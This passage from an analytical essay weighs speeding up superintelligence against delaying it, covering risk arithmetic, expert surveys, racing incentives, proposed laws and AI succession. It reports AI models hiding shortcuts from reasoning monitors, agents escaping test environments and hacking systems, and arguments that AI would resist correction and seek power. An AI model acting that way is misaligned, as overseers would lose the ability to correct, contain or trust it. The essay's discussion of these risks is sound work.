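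### If the danger never passes

Thorstad objects that saving humanity this century is worth surprisingly little if it will face the same danger in the next. As Harris explains in a summary of Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad denies that making extinction slightly less likely must be by far the best use of our resources, even though the future could be vast.

Let *r* now stand for the risk of extinction in each century, and suppose that it never changes. If every century that humanity completes is worth *v*, the future has an expected value of:

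*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk stays at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would survive another five centuries on average. Removing this century's risk would raise that to six. The gain is one century whatever the risk, because a higher risk means there is more to prevent now but less future to save. People who believe that existential risk is very high therefore weaken their own case for reducing it, unless they also believe that it will fall.

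Most of them do believe that. The astronomer Carl Sagan, Parfit and Ord all suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how not to. For Bostrom's arithmetic to work, the danger has to fall extremely low afterwards:

| Risk per century after this one | Average future if humanity survives this century | Value of one percentage point less risk now |
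|---|---|---|
| One in six | 600 years | 6 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| One in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Thorstad doubts that anything will bring the risk down so far or so soon. Self-sufficient settlements on other planets, which some people hope will keep any one disaster from killing everyone, may be centuries away, and a hostile AI could follow people to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that rising wealth could lower the risk, and say that their current model answers Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft. The model does explain why the risk might fall, but the risk can fall as far as the last row requires only if growth never stops.

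Superintelligence is a more promising way to keep the risk low. A system that reliably did what people wanted could detect new diseases within hours, prevent wars and watch for other dangerous AI, and keep doing so for a very long time. Nobody knows whether this would work, but even a 1 per cent chance that it lowered the risk to one in 10 million per century would make reducing the risk now by one percentage point worth about 100,000 years.

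Thorstad's argument helps accelerationists less than they might hope. If existential risk stays high, reducing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about six years, but most of the trillions of future people supposedly lost through delay would never exist anyway. The choice between speed and safety then depends on the interests of the next few generations.

### Speeding up some technologies and not others

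The growth models mostly treat technology as one thing that moves faster or slower, but people can often choose which parts to speed up. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, or holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases might well do more for safety than changing the pace of all research.

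In the timing model's example with a 10 per cent risk, the best possible wait still leaves about a 5 per cent chance of disaster. If better vaccines and fewer nuclear weapons halved the background risk, the chance of disaster would fall to about 3 per cent, and the best wait would grow from 33 to 46 years. Doubling the pace of safety research would also reduce the chance of disaster to about 3 per cent, but the best wait would shrink to 23 years. Someone who is impatient for superintelligence therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research.

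Accelerationists can object to favoring protective research over dangerous research because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will protect us. The e/acc founders see the same problem in all central planning. Accelerationists can also say that an authority with the power to forbid a line of research will use that power to protect itself. Many people who fear extinction like the idea of favoring protective research but worry about how it works in practice. For example, training chatbots on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it made the products so useful that it helped start the current AI race.

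Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to find common ground in a November 2023 essay. He called his approach d/acc, where the *d* stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy as well as differential development. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters that remove viruses, software without security holes, and tools that help readers spot false claims online. He prefers defences that people can use themselves, because they make everyone safer without giving a government more power.

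This addresses much of what Verdon fears, but an accelerationist can still doubt that defensive technology can be separated so neatly from offensive technology. An AI that finds security holes for a company to fix will find them just as well for a thief. General progress in AI may also be the fastest way to get better defences, in which case holding it back would delay them.

For people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears, d/acc defends against the wrong threat. Air filters and secure software protect people from terrorists and criminals, but a superintelligence could look for a weakness no human had thought of. Spreading powerful AI widely would also make it much harder to recall if it turned out to be dangerous.

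Buterin responded to this worry in January 2025 by suggesting a last resort. The world should, he argued, be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if superintelligence seemed dangerously close. One way would be to build AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve them every week. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably think two years far too short, and Verdon would have good reason to worry about who could order the cut.

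## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and whether delay reduces it

Calculating how long to delay superintelligence requires knowing the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and how much each year of delay would reduce that chance. Nobody has measured either. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain may still doubt that a pause would prevent it, while a person who puts the risk at 5 per cent may support a long pause if it would work.

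### Verdon's case against doom

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Verdon for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans. Verdon said he didn't have one. He thinks people evolved to dwell on frightening futures, so those who try to estimate the risk imagine too many bad outcomes and too few good ones. When he meets someone who expects doom, he asks for the sequence of events that would lead to it and the probability of each. He says one of those events is very often physically impossible or highly unlikely.

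The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems with the goals people intend are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% |
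| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate of the risk to more than 10 per cent. The first two steps in his argument now look close to certain, since companies are spending enormous sums to build advanced AI systems. Setting both to 100 per cent and leaving the other four unchanged gives about 10 per cent.

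Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also mislead. If six steps are each 70 per cent likely, the chance of all six is only 12 per cent, so almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The same method can make a good outcome look unlikely. If it needs five things to go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, the total is 33 per cent.

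Verdon also has reasons to expect AI to go well. Companies keep running the models that people find useful, and he thinks this selects for well-behaved AI, much as people turned wolves into dogs. When Fridman read him a proposal to make companies spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety, he answered that businesses would spend whatever it took to make products reliable enough to sell. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law, because customers would want proof.

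Markets do punish a chatbot that makes harmful mistakes, but mostly when those mistakes hurt the customer. If a company with 5,000 employees runs a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, it puts about 82 million expected lives at stake, only 50 of them among its own staff. If everyone died, no customer would be left to sue. The comparison with dogs is also reassuring mainly because dogs never became cleverer than their breeders. Verdon thinks humans working with AI may outcompete AI alone. That was true in chess for some years after computers first beat the world champion, but today a human partner adds little or nothing to the best programs.

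His other main reason is competition. He doesn't expect one company to leap ahead and stay there, because rivals have caught up so far, and he wants open-source models to follow close behind the leaders so that no single AI can dominate. This would make it harder for one system to take over. But rivals restrain each other for their own benefit. European empires checked one another for centuries, and this did little to protect the people they colonised. Superintelligences that held each other in check would likewise protect humans only if some of them cared to.

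Verdon thinks concentrated control of AI, which he calls the "darkest timeline", is a more likely danger than rogue AI. He says history gives us data on what people do with too much power, whereas fears of rogue AI come from films like *The Terminator*. Experts share some of this worry. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that assumption, the experts expected little change. So Verdon may well be right about the danger, but these experts expect fast progress to increase it.

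### Why a capable system might seek power

The fear of rogue AI has a better basis than films. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate it from the danger that people will misuse AI, for example to design a deadly virus. They set out the argument about rogue AI roughly as follows:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat.
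2. Whatever its final goal, an AI will probably find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
3. An AI that can improve itself may become much more intelligent than people in a short time.
4. When people notice that its goals are wrong and try to correct it, it will have a reason to resist.
5. A superintelligence would probably win that contest.

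Thorstad, who doubts that reducing existential risk is worth as much as longtermists think, attacks the second step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI is an existential threat, someone has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

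Thorstad grants that training often produces slightly wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were very simple systems. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

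The tumour test shows that a language model can understand what people want even when they say it badly, a possibility that early arguments about AI risk tended to overlook. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a model could understand what people want and still act against it, just as a fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

Thorstad may also ask his opponents to prove too much. He looks for evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but a single one could be enough if nothing stopped it. Very few people have tried to conquer a continent, for example, but those few killed millions.

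Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with theorems. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and proved that for most possible goals it helps to keep options open. Suppose an AI can reach three different outcomes if it stays on and only one if somebody switches it off. If each of the four is equally likely to be its goal, staying on is best in three cases out of four. With 99 outcomes instead of three, staying on is best in 99 cases out of 100.

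Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish that AI would seek power on a catastrophic scale either. Developers don't pick goals at random, so a result about most possible goals is weak evidence about the goals training produces. He makes a good case that catastrophic power-seeking is not the default for every capable mind, but this doesn't settle how likely it is in the systems companies are now building.

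### What the surveys found

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. News reports turned this into a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, which simplified the result because the question also covered futures in which people survive but never regain control. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the result.

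Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
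|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because they include a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, which might not be existential, but exclude a takeover that killed no one. The median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if AI progress is rapid.

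Individual estimates differ far more than the medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. In September 2026 a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The same month, Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

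Estimates depend heavily on who gives them. Before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, attendees gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, three times the researchers' mean. They had chosen to attend, and the wording differed slightly from the original. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the original question. Their median was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models learned from much the same human writing.

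Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so these numbers can't establish whether the risk is 5 per cent or 15. Yet that difference can determine which policy is better. In the simple timing model, if research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, someone who counts only people now alive should launch once the risk is below about 13 per cent. They should therefore launch at once if the risk equals the 2023 survey's median, but wait about four years if it equals the mean. Under the impersonal standard, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the wait is about 19 years for the median and 42 for the mean.

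The surveys show that serious concern is common among people who know the technology, and that few of them can rule out disaster confidently enough to justify the fastest possible progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

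### How AI systems have behaved

Both camps can cite the behaviour of real systems. Barnett, who favours faster AI, observes that language models have become steadily better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that this is a pretence. Google says in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

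But Google also reports a more worrying result from a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gave this as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning. It is also a problem for Verdon's comparison with dogs, because buyers, like that training run, can penalise only the faults that somebody sees.

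Other AI systems have got past barriers meant to contain them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

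None of these incidents was an attempt to overthrow humanity, and an accelerationist can fairly add that the companies found the problems, disclosed them and were able to respond. Someone who fears extinction can reply that the barriers failed against systems far weaker than a superintelligence. The incidents show that AI agents can do serious things nobody authorised, which is one of the steps towards catastrophe, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would then seek control.

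Good behaviour in ordinary use is similarly limited as evidence of safety. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A million tests without a failure would put the rate below about three in a million, but only in situations like those tested. The most important situation to test is one in which an AI could successfully seize power, and nobody can run that test safely.

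### Whether technology becomes safe through use

Barnett argues that delay would do little to reduce the risk, because people make technology safe by using it. Aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthetics all became safer as millions of people used them, accidents exposed their faults, and engineers fixed the next version. He doesn't think years of abstract thought or small laboratory experiments could have replaced that experience. If AI is similar, a pause would mostly interrupt this process of learning from use.

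The history of aviation supports him only in part. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, and the authorities grounded the fleet. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the planes. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers in 1958. Engineers needed the crashes to discover the fault, but understanding it took a pause and laboratory tests, and the delay did little harm.

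Engineers could learn from the crashes of the Comet airliner because people were still alive to fix the design. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to fix the next version. So Barnett's argument depends on how many survivable failures are likely to come before a fatal one. If one serious failure in 100 is fatal to humanity, there is about a 90 per cent chance of at least ten survivable failures first. If half are fatal, the chance is about one in 1,000.

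Some warnings will probably come before a catastrophe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. But the lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. Unlike an aeroplane under inspection, an AI that understands its tests might behave well until it no longer needs to.

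Learning through use also takes time. If a company replaces its model every few months, people have little chance to discover the faults of one version before the next arrives. Barnett's argument is a good reason to release AI gradually and a reason against a total halt, but it doesn't support going as fast as possible.

Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. But the gap between 2 and 10 per cent in the table probably overstates how much a deliberate delay would reduce the risk. A forecaster who learns that AI is still only an assistant in 2030 may conclude that dangerous AI is harder to build than expected, and a pause would not make it harder to build.

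OpenAI's 11-day pause in the autumn shows on a small scale how delay can help. The company says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI had a specific problem to solve, but nobody can list the problems that researchers would have to solve during a ten-year pause, or knows how quickly they would solve them.

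### Rivals, stockpiles and enforcement

Many people building AI say they would like to slow down but can't do so unless others do too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki later called the idea of racing at all costs "absurd", and that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

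Verdon told Fridman that talk of doom might help the biggest AI companies obtain rules that keep out smaller rivals. Some rules could do that, but a limit on the most advanced systems would restrict the leading companies most, and a researcher who quits one of them has little to gain from protecting its market.

A simple example shows why it is hard for a country to slow down alone. Two equally advanced countries can each race or go slowly. Winning is worth 100 to a country, coming second is worth 50, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both go slowly and 20 per cent if either races. Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

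| Expected value to us | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We go slowly | 67.5 | 40 |
| We race | 80 | 60 |

If racing carries a 20 per cent risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 60 when they could have had 67.5. If the risk is 40 per cent, racing against a slow rival is worth only 60, less than the 67.5 each gets when both go slowly. Each country therefore prefers to go slowly as long as the other does, and this holds for any risk above 32.5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that leaders who expected disaster would have no reason to start a race. But even at 40 per cent, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, so each would need some way to check what the other was doing.

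Concern about China makes such an agreement harder. President Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). National security specialists seem less sure that leadership is worth the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 practitioners and policymakers for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, and 61 per cent put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above their own risk threshold for continuing to push for American leadership. The survey closed before the latest incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models.

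Computing power could also build up during a pause. Suppose a treaty stops large training runs for two years while the world's supply of AI chips keeps doubling each year. When the pause ends, developers have four times as much computing power. If better algorithms also halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, the effective increase is 16-fold. Progress that would have come in steps, with time to study each one, could then arrive almost at once. Bostrom warned about such a jump, and the risk of one is a strong objection to a pause that limits only training. Governments could reduce this risk by also limiting the supply of chips, or by making developers scale up slowly after the pause.

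A pause on AI would be easier to enforce than one on most software, because the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia dominates the design, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Verdon told Fridman that this concentration is a point of failure, because anyone who captured one of these companies could control the whole field. The same concentration would let a few governments track most of the hardware if they agreed to. Verdon wants to spread computing power much more widely, which would protect against his dark timeline but make a pause far harder to enforce.

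It is still unclear who would enforce a delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that halting the race would take "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks this could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Those treaties took years, even though the two superpowers could count missiles from space. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or serving an old one, so inspectors would need access to the building or the chips.

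### What each side wants from governments

Verdon told Fridman that he wants a "separation of AI and state". He thinks governments should leave safety spending and audits to the market, protect open-source AI, and avoid any partnership with the leading companies that could become a cartel. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown is possible if people decide they need one. These tools would be useful even to someone who thinks the risk is low.

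A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the closest proposal in the US Congress to the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want. It would pause AI development until safeguards are in place and ban superintelligence completely. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of voters polled agreed with the proposal. The Associated Press poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. These results are bad news for accelerationists who hope to win elections, but they don't show that a pause would work.

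Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI without stopping it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Requiring approval for a release or blocking it would do little about a system that became dangerous during training.

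The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could also prevent a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028.

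## Whether AI successors would make up for the loss of humanity

Machines that replaced humanity might go on to settle the stars, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. If the far future matters because somebody will be there to enjoy it, human extinction might not waste that future. The two camps' values differ most on this question, and people within each camp also disagree about it.

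### A catastrophe of replacement

Barnett contrasts AI with an asteroid to argue against Bostrom's case for safety, which assumes that extinction would lose the whole future. He expects that AI systems able to destroy humanity would build their own civilization and might spread across the cosmos. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". In his view, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical one. He concludes that people should weigh the danger to those eight billion against the lives that AI could save, without counting the trillions of future lives.

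Someone who agrees with him can add that every generation dies and leaves the world to people born later, and nobody thinks this wastes the future. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the essay, asked whether the dinosaurs would have called their extinction bad, even though it may have allowed humans to evolve. But parents usually choose to have the children who succeed them, and those children don't usually kill them.

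Some AI catastrophes would leave no successor. Toby Tremlett, another reader, pointed out that people might misuse AI to make a biological weapon before any AI could survive on its own. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the computers would stop. Bostrom's argument would then apply in full.

Where AI does survive, everything depends on how its future compares with ours. David Denkenberger objected that Barnett's conclusion holds only if the two futures are worth almost exactly the same. Let *w* be the average value of a future under AI successors, as a share of the value of a human one. If the future lasts a billion years and the risk is low, removing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth a delay of about:

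10 million × (1 − *w*) years

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years assumes that *w*, the value of a future with AI successors relative to one with humanity, is 0. If *w* is 0.5, the reduction in risk still justifies a delay of 5 million years, and if *w* is 0.99 it justifies 100,000. The far future becomes negligible in the calculation only if *w* is within about a ten-millionth of 1. If *w* is above 1, replacement would be an improvement, and the same arithmetic would favour it.

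An accelerationist can rightly answer that nobody knows whether *w* is above or below 1, but wrongly keeping humanity is easier to correct than wrongly replacing it. If machines would make much better use of the universe than people, humanity could find this out and build them later, and by Bostrom's reckoning even a century's wait would lose very little of the future's value. If humanity dies and its successors turn out to be worthless, nobody can reverse the decision. Barnett's better defence is his doubt that preventing a takeover now would keep humans in control for long.

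### What e/acc hopes will happen

The founders of e/acc don't see succession as a catastrophe. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord argue that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and that to reach it "the light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move into non-biological bodies. They recommend working on this directly. They think people will one day see attachment to the human form as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that we would not be here if every species in our ancestry had feared the branches that split off from it.

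The e/acc position does not amount to wanting people dead. When Lex Fridman asked on his podcast whether AI might replace humans, Verdon said the most likely future was one in which people augment themselves with AI. He expected some AI to have no tie to biology, but thought "both will coexist". According to Truthdig, he and a colleague wrote that the loss of consciousness in the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome", and he says e/acc aims to minimise existential risk "to life itself, as a whole".

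Verdon's hope for coexistence seems sincere, but his theory gives it little support. Fridman raised an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection favours AI over humans. Verdon replied that it wasn't clear that AI alone would beat humans working with AI. But shortly before, he had said that the world will converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest. If that arrangement has no people in it, his principle favours a world without them, in which "life itself, as a whole" could still survive.

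Other accelerationists are blunter. Shapira's opponent in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* puts the chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity at 30 per cent and is content with that.

### Whether competition favours conscious minds

The founders briefly consider the worry that the universe could be left to clever machines that feel nothing. They say there is no need to fear "zombie" intelligence, because it would be at a disadvantage against conscious minds. They also suppose that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. They offer no evidence for either claim.

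Life on Earth doesn't suggest that selection for energy and replication generally favours consciousness. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that plants contain about 80 per cent of the carbon in all living things, while animals contain less than half of one per cent. Plants also capture nearly all the sunlight that life on land depends on, so they do better than animals when judged by captured energy.

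The founders could reply that they mean only higher intelligence, which plants don't have. Whether their claim is true then depends on what consciousness does. Consciousness may be the best way to do some job, such as combining many kinds of information to deal with a new problem, in which case competition between intelligent machines would preserve it. But it may be only how brains happen to do that job, and a machine could do it differently. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. If consciousness used extra energy without improving performance, competition would tend to remove it. Bostrom explored this possibility in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, imagining minds that hand over one task after another to efficient specialised software until no consciousness remains.

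Verdon himself told Fridman that if we ever observed alien life, it would most likely be a swarm of self-replicating probes travelling between the stars. Such probes might be conscious, but they would hardly need to be. If they are the kind of life that spreads best, then outcompeting other life is no sign of an inner life worth preserving.

Even if competition favoured consciousness, it wouldn't have to favour happiness. Chickens are among the most successful birds in history at replicating, with more than 20 billion alive at any one time, but most live in crowded sheds and die within weeks. An economy of conscious machines could likewise select for workers who suffer whenever they stop working.

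### Sutton's case for welcoming successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward, gives a more careful defence of succession. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
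3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step of Sutton's argument assumes that countries can't agree to limit one technology unless they agree about almost everything, but they have already agreed to limit some weapons while disagreeing about much else. The fourth step is plausible between species, since people decide what happens to chimpanzees, but much less so within a species, because high intelligence often doesn't lead to political power. Sutton's conclusion is also milder than it first sounds, because he counts augmented humans among the possible successors.

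Even if succession by AI is inevitable, it could be bad, so Sutton needs a separate argument that people should welcome it. He presents it as a step in the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. In his account, living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designed minds could understand themselves and improve on their design. His talk abstract *The future of AI* recommends embracing this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that we can choose to see such minds as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve.

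Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since nobody would feel comfortable handing the future to the Nazis just because they were human. He compared AI to children, whose careers we shouldn't plan but whom we should raise to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, and thought that people who see the present world as bad, as he does, will be more open to change. But a bad situation can get worse, as Patel illustrated with the Russians who wanted to be rid of the tsar and got the Bolsheviks.

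Sutton isn't entirely consistent about how well succession will go. NUS News reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" for the world, but he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. He also said it was very important that change be voluntary and not imposed on people. By that standard, an AI that killed everyone would not be a success, however brilliant its civilization. Even a peaceful succession might fail, because a worker who has to accept a brain implant to keep her job isn't choosing it freely.

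### A Disneyland without children

Bostrom gave the best-known picture of a worthless succession in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to benefit from them, and called it "a Disneyland without children".

Barnett thinks the worry that AI successors might not be conscious rests on a deep confusion, the unjustified assumption that biology has some special quality that computers can't reproduce. Some people do assume that, but Bostrom doesn't. His larger estimate of what delay would lose includes 10<sup>25</sup> digital people around every star. He thinks machines can be conscious and fears that people, or other machines, will build ones that aren't. A person who expects a perfect simulation of a brain to feel pain can still doubt that a self-replicating mining robot would.

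Recent research can narrow this question but can't settle it. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used several scientific theories of consciousness to draw up a list of 14 features to look for in an AI system. One theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so they looked for something similar in the software. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one.

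Their method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory reject this because they think consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, so an ordinary digital computer could copy everything a brain computes and still feel nothing. Experiments haven't decided between the theories. A study of 256 people, published in *Nature* in 2025 and designed jointly by supporters of integrated information theory and the broadcasting theory, contradicted important predictions of both.

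Asking an AI whether it has feelings doesn't help much in finding out whether it does. Language models learn from the writing of people who describe their feelings, so they would probably talk about feelings whether or not they had any. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to address this problem by planting a concept in a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Their best model identified the planted concept about a fifth of the time. This is some evidence that a model can report on its own internal states, but that ability doesn't establish that the model has subjective experience, and nobody has a test that would.

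For decisions about succession, this uncertainty matters more than the average person's guess about machine consciousness. A company that wrongly decides its chatbot can feel wastes some money on the chatbot's welfare, but if humanity hands over the universe to AI on the same mistaken belief, it loses everything Bostrom hoped to save.

### Why conscious successors might still be worthless

In a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by goals that don't derive from human ones would contain almost nothing of worth. He asked readers to imagine a mind with every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the best experience and repeat it until the stars burned out. The mind could be conscious, even blissful, but most people would think something had gone terribly wrong. If leaving out one value can do so much damage, a mind with a randomly chosen goal,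 such as making as many paperclips as possible, would have almost no chance of producing love, curiosity or jokes.

This argument doesn't favor biological beings over machines. According to Torres, Yudkowsky has hoped for a "glorious transhumanist future". He would welcome machine descendants that cared about one another and found the universe interesting, but he doesn't expect them to appear by accident.

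The comparison with a random goal is the weak point. Companies train AI on vast amounts of human writing and then reward it for being helpful and honest, so its values may end up far closer to ours than a random goal would be. Barnett thinks today's models already seem ethical in the great majority of conversations. Yudkowsky would reply that evolution "trained" humans to have as many descendants as possible, yet humans invented contraception to avoid having them. Training can produce goals that match the intended ones while a mind is weak but diverge from them once it has more options.

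The way AI came to power would also be evidence about its values. An AI that had killed eight billion people would be less likely to found a kind civilization than one to which people had willingly handed control. Violent founders can have decent descendants, as the Vikings did, but the Vikings already loved their children and enjoyed stories, and an AI might have no similar values to build on.

Dylan Richardson, commenting on Barnett's essay, thought Barnett was far too confident that AI minds would be roughly like ours. They might exist only in short bursts that end with each task, merge into one enormous mind, or feel mostly pain. If they felt mostly pain, *w* would be below zero, and a successful AI civilization would be worse than an empty universe.

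### What killing people leaves out

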